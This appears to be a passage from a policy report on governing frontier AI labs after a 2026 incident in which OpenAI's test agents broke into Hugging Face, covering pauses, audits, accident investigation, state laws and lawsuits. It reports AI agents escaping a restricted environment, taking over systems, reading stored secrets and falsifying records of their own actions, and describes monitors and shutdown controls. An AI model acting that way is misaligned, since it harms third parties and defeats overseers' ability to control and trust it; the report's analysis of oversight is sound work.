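The crisis does show that a board's legal authority has little force if the staff and the main investor can make the company worthless by leaving. But delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and it's hard to imagine 700 people resigning because a launch slipped by a month. The directors also gave hardly any explanation in 2023. A committee that published a worrying test result and asked for a delay might well get one.

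However, the pressure on directors may be growing. According to The Next Web, OpenAI and Anthropic are both heading for stock market listings, after which a delayed release could quickly cut the value of the company and its employees' shares.

### Staff who object

Employees who fail to persuade their managers can resign and say why. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, did so in May 2024. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike said that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. Altman agreed that there was a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI then broke up the team.

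This case is about budgets rather than a particular release, but it may matter more, because a company that gives its safety researchers too little computing power will have fewer test results that could justify stopping a release. It also shows that even a senior executive with direct access to the leadership could lose the argument, although we mainly have his side.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but thought the risk from current models was low. People with similar fears about the future can therefore disagree about whether the company should stop now.

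By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports wrote that month that Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to. Robinson was unusually well placed to know how the company turned its test results into public statements, but a judgment about a whole culture is hard to check. An account of one report that identified a result staff wanted to include and the person who removed it would be much better evidence.

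OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers who had reportedly raised alarms may frighten the remaining staff more than resignations do, because it suggests speaking up is dangerous. The dismissal was retaliation if OpenAI would have kept other employees who did the same things but had never complained. Either way, employees deciding whether to report a problem will act on what they believe happened, so the company has a strong interest in showing that its reasons were good.

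On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. One argument for leaving is that these companies need talented staff and benefit from the reputation of their safety researchers, even when they ignore those researchers' advice. In the crisis of 2023, employees reversed a board decision in less than a week by threatening together to resign. The same threat could presumably stop a dangerous release. Leike's case suggests that one person resigning alone has far less power.

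The argument for staying at the company is that somebody has to make the decisions, and if the most worried people leave, less worried colleagues will make them. For example, OpenAI's rule about pausing after 30 minutes of doubt requires staff to judge whether an alert is false. People inside the company also see problems long before outsiders do, and may be able to report them, depending on their legal protection.

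Whether an employee should stay or leave probably depends on what they have the authority to decide. Someone who can halt a training run has a strong reason to stay, but the reason is much weaker for someone whose warnings go to a group that advises an executive who usually rejects its advice.

### OpenAI's two pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on research computers if the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The new monitoring alone used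 about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

These decisions were expensive, and they count against the view that companies always give in to commercial pressure. But they came after an embarrassing public incident, when carrying on as before would also have been expensive. A pause prompted by a test result that nobody outside the company knew about would be stronger evidence.

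The second pause came closer to that. On 20 September a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network's filters and used it to contact an outside chatbot, apparently for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half more hours to end the run manually.

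OpenAI had announced the 30-minute rule a month earlier, so the staff seem to have missed the limit by about two hours. They may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. They still responded faster than on 19 July, when OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. But the delay shows that a written rule and a working monitor aren't enough if nobody checks that the model has stopped.

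OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned a new one with better alignment. The public heard about the pause around 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and reports that the company expected to pause again.

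### New rules for models and managers

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to define escalation triggers, behaviours that staff must report upwards, with a set response for each level of severity. The triggers include attempts by a model to get past its limits and unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a trigger would have required the team that saw the message board in May to report it. The decision rights that OpenAI promised to clarify also cover who notifies outsiders affected by an incident.

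During the second pause, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for them.

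In November, OpenAI described the resulting system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If Control Room itself breaks down, the output of frontier research models also stops. This is a good response to the failure in September, when a fault in the system left a model running.

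Some of these changes restrict what models can do, while others restrict what managers can decide.

| Change | Whom it restricts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training without live internet access | Models | Managers can grant exceptions |
| Monitoring of all frontier research models | Models | Somebody has to act on the alerts |
| Halt within 35 seconds | Models | Somebody has to give the order |
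| Automatic pause when a model reaches the internet | Models, and managers until the restart | Managers may restart too soon |
| Pause after 30 minutes of doubt | Staff on call | Staff missed the limit in September |
| Safety review before each stage | Managers, if reviewers can refuse | The chief executive has the final say |
| Safety documentation before training continues | Managers | OpenAI has not finished the framework |
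| Advisory group settles disputes about disclosing incidents | Managers | The chief executive appoints the group |

The 35-second halt would have made little difference in June, though it attracted attention because it's easy to picture. The staff on call could have stopped the suspicious run and advised against it. In September, too, almost all the delay came before anyone gave an order that worked. Cutting the last step to 35 seconds helps only after a person decides to stop or an automatic system triggers the halt.

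The automatic pause restricts managers more, because it changes what happens if nobody makes a decision. In June the run would have stopped only if someone had argued for stopping it. Now work stops automatically if a model reaches the internet, and someone has to argue for restarting it. Error budgets restrict the managers of online services in the same way.

That makes the restart the most important decision, as it was on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents got back onto the internet the next day. In its August plan, OpenAI lists the right to approve restarts among those it will clarify, but doesn't say who will have it. A research manager with a deadline may end the pause as soon as the most obvious fault is fixed. The Safety and Security Committee would be slower and less expert, but the chief executive can't overrule it. OpenAI could require the committee's approval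 to restart after the most serious incidents and let staff decide after smaller ones.

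## Checks from outside the company

OpenAI can rewrite any rule it has imposed on itself, and its directors depend on managers for most of what they know about the company. Outside bodies can compare several companies and publish findings managers would prefer to keep private. Some can also demand documents or hold every competitor to the same rule, and each body needs different information.

| Outside body | What it can do that insiders can't | What it needs |
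|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Check a company's claims without a stake in its launch dates | Models, test results, decision records and interviews |
| Accident investigator | Work out why something failed and publish the causes | Logs, internal messages and witnesses |
| Confidential reporting service | Collect warnings from staff at rival companies | Frank reports from people who trust it |
| Regulator | Set the same minimum for every company | Prompt reports of incidents and near misses |
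| State attorney general | Demand records and sue | Evidence that a company broke the law |

### What an audit examines

A third-party audit is an independent body's assessment of a developer's systems and practices. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, sets out how such audits could work. Auditors would check whether a company's safety claims are true, and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and the industry's best standards. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

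The proposal has four levels of assurance. At higher levels auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors see of the company's decisions | Rough cost | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Documents about one system, and interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Several months or more | Decision records, escalation logs, and interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
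| 3 | Several years | Any decision, and major ones as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and his co-authors say the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. As of January, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 impossible.

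A level 1 audit would probably have missed OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the suspicious run continue. The auditors might have read the company's policy on alerts, but they wouldn't have checked whether staff followed it. At level 2 they could have read the alert log and asked the on-call staff for their reasons. But auditors look only at a sample, and they might have picked a different week.

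### Auditing the company as well as its models

An audit can assess a model correctly but still lead to wrong conclusions about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and describes several ways it can happen. Auditors may examine the best-known product and miss a riskier model that only staff use. They may test a model only with its safeguards on, when the company also runs it without them. Or they may find that the public product is secure without checking the computers where the company trains its models.

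The first two mistakes would have mattered in June 2026, when OpenAI's unreleased research model was running with weakened safeguards. A perfect audit of ChatGPT would have revealed nothing about that model.

Under the proposal, auditors would therefore examine models, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware records can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned. Governance covers who decides on a release, how staff respond to incidents, and whether everyone knows who is responsible for what. Interviews can also reveal a habit of cutting corners that isn't recorded in any document.

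In January, Brundage and his co-authors knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. This is good evidence for the critics' claim that AI safety pays too little attention to how organisations make decisions. But the co-authors include Stephen Casper, Yoshua Bengio, and staff from METR and Apollo Research, so prominent members of the AI safety community had noticed the gap and wanted to fill it.

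The proposal covers only developers, so it would not apply to an army that uses AI to choose targets or a welfare agency that uses it to calculate debts. It also leaves out structural risks, because no single company's records would show them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Financial auditing shows how a client can compromise its auditor. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could have lost both fees if its auditors had upset Enron's managers.

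*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that lead auditors own no shares in the company they examine, that audit firms not depend heavily on one client, and that people wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. Under the proposal, fees would never depend on the findings. An auditor paid by the company may still soften a report to win the next contract, so the paper also discusses having insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator pay instead.

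An experiment on pollution suggests that outside checks can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a system that assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. The auditors also knew that some of their readings would be rechecked. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

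A safety culture is harder to recheck than a pollution reading. Changing who pays for the check also doesn't solve the problem of access. METR reviewed the Hugging Face incident without payment and still worried about whether it would be invited again. A legal right of access would ease that worry more than a change in funding would.

### Accident investigation

American aviation separates investigating the causes of crashes from punishing those responsible. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose own decisions may have contributed to a crash. The Board's investigators secure the flight recorders, question witnesses, and examine training, maintenance and management as well as the aircraft. American law keeps the Board's conclusions about the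 cause out of lawsuits for damages, which gives people less reason to hide their mistakes.

An AI version would need a law requiring companies to report serious incidents and preserve the evidence. Investigators would also need to set their own scope, which METR couldn't do. Investigators with legal powers could have asked for the messages between the team that saw the agents' message board in May and the people who restarted the tests in July.

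AI companies would also need a more trustworthy equivalent of the flight recorder, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions. Investigators need logs that agents can't alter, and probably a secure room at the company where they can examine dangerous models without risking a leak.

Keeping investigation separate from blame may leave victims feeling that nobody has answered for the harm. Aviation partly avoids this by letting courts and regulators run their own cases. A new AI board could do the same, though staff who expect a lawsuit may still say little to investigators.

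### Confidential reports

Accident investigators usually start work after the harm is done, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a service that lets pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes in confidence. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

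Auditing depends on trust, which is easy to lose. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites surveys of the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the government's behalf. In those surveys, 39% felt undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

A similar service for AI should probably sit outside both the companies and the bodies that can fine them. Staff could report that an agent had escaped a test, or that a manager had ignored an alert. Anonymity would be difficult to protect. Thousands of airline crews might report the same kind of near miss, but if a report describes hundreds of agents taking over a software service, almost everyone in the industry will guess which company it came from. The reporting service might have to combine reports from several companies and publish them months later, which would make them less useful for preventing the next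 incident.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all put duties on large developers. A code of practice spells out the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs can more easily show that it complies with the act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
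|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same | Keep a safety framework and assign responsibility for risk throughout the company |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal models | Cover their risks in the framework and regularly send the state summaries of risk assessments | Much as in California | Mostly covers models that a company intends to put on the market |
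| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff, and an anonymous channel inside the company | No special protection beyond general labour law | General EU protection, and a promise in the code not to retaliate |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

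A company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but only up to $1 million per violation in California.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises binding. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covers the first public test of this. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denies the accusation.

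The European code gives outsiders a larger role. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies that sign it must let independent evaluators examine their models, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January.

SB 53's whistleblower rules address some of the pressures that kept earlier OpenAI staff quiet. A developer can't use a contract to stop safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it can't punish them for raising the danger with a manager. But these protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer in another department who saw agents using a message board would have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired might qualify under SB 53, depending on their jobs and what they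 reported.

### What the laws missed in July 2026

Under SB 53, the main types of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The Hugging Face break-in caused far less harm than this. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

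That exclusion may be narrower than it sounds. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. ExploitGym tested hacking, and some agents falsified their records, so the exception may not apply. However, the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could easily dispute that it did.

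Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for a policy institute, that the break-in probably also falls below the thresholds in New York's act and a similar Illinois law. They add that even when an incident qualifies, these laws require little more than a summary. California's reports also go to an emergency office, not to the public. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law is still strong but the work isn't finished.

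In Europe, the main gap was the research model's status, because OpenAI never put it on the market. European officials have a better argument for asking about the role of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that repeated part of the attack. But the European Commission could not fine developers until 2 August, four days after OpenAI found the last running copy of the research model.

A lower threshold, requiring a report whenever agents took over an internal system, might have helped in time. OpenAI discovered such a takeover on 5 July. A 72-hour deadline would have produced a report by 8 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, but a 15-day deadline would have allowed it to arrive as late as 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Two days is very little time for an official to react, so the greater benefit might have been within the company. Just after OpenAI had restarted the tests,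 somebody there would have had to write and sign an account of what the agents had done.

Covino and colleagues want reporting rules for internal models that specify what a report contains, who receives it and when. They also suggest that Congress ask every frontier developer how often its internal agents exceeded their authority in the past year, and what rules determine when leaders are told. The second question is about how the organisation makes decisions, and it's the one OpenAI answered least fully in its account of what happened in July.

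### The official inquiries

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), blames the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Pennsylvania joined a group of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI. The state's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, wrongly says that OpenAI had released the experimental model. The mistake is important because many legal duties begin with a release. Montana is also investigating, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

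Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September as chairman of a US Senate subcommittee on homeland security and governmental affairs. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Hawley sent the company 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October, and called it reckless that tests continued after staff had detected the agents' behaviour. That criticism concerns managers' decisions. No answers seem to have become public. Senators from both parties also sent OpenAI questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

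Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley also used recent warnings about existential risk to strengthen the case for the inquiry. These warnings helped to direct attention towards a company's decisions, the opposite of what the displacement claim predicts. It is only one case, but it involves a legislator, and evidence about legislators has been scarce.

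The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, confirmed its investigation of AI companies on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). In October, Curi's *Scoop* (2026) reported that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites Curi's source as saying that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency plans to make executives testify.

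The FTC is asking whether companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. Managers' decisions matter to that question, especially if a company advertised careful monitoring while its managers had chosen not to monitor some tests. But a company could make a reckless decision without deceiving anybody, and a case about deception might not cover it.

California has gone furthest, serving a subpoena on 30 September and suing OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable in light of OpenAI's decision" to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. It also blames the company's internal culture. The complaint therefore starts with the company's conduct, as Nguyen and colleagues wanted investigators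 to do.

*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and no court has yet tested the allegations. Still, nobody could have learned the total from OpenAI's published reports, and it took investigators with legal powers to obtain it.

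The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so the state doesn't need to show that the break-in met SB 53's definition of an incident. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted only the undisclosed incidents, of which there were at least 53, the penalty would start at about $265,000. If it counted a million misled users, the penalty would be $5 billion. California also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, which could affect later decisions more than a small fine would.

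Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, before the break-in, alleging that they had ignored safety warnings about ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2026). The lawsuit is also about what the company's leaders knew and did.

### Objections and replies

There may be too few qualified auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. The paper suggests training academics and letting specialist groups work under a lead auditor.

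The shortage probably matters less for the work that critics of AI safety care about most. Law firms and accountants already know how to read decision records and interview staff, though they would need help to understand what a model did. Money isn't a great obstacle either. At the proposal's lowest estimate, level 2 audits of five companies would cost about $5 million, or 0.3% of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

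Auditors and regulators may also become too friendly with the industry. Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more demand for audits. The proposal recommends a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. The American body's inspectors still find auditors who complete checklists but miss larger problems. Using several kinds of outside body gives some protection, because a company would find it harder to win over auditors, prosecutors and its former staff all at once.

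Paper compliance is a more serious problem under laws like SB 53. A company that risks a penalty for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less. It could replace "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing", which would lower its legal risk without improving safety. European officials can at least question whether a company's measures are adequate. Auditors can also repeat a company's tests and compare its rules with its logs, but only if the rules are specific enough to check.

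The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that companies need stronger incentives and accountability to use the safety methods that already exist. Rules that add paperwork could therefore do a lot of good by making companies adopt known precautions, even if they do nothing about unknown dangers.

The remaining objection is that outside checks won't bind rivals abroad. In January, Brundage and his co-authors knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release, and data laws in both China and the United States make cross-border audits difficult. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones might catch up without taking the same care.

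European law applies to any developer that sells its models in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Staff of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which argues that sharing safety research often helps every country with little loss of competitive advantage. The fourth level of audit is meant for agreements between rivals who expect each other to cheat, though nobody can carry it out yet.

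Many precautions would also help a company against foreign rivals. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company. Foreign spies could exploit the same weaknesses to steal a model. An audit that finds them takes little time and protects the company's lead. The objection is much stronger against long compulsory pauses, which a rival abroad could use to catch up.
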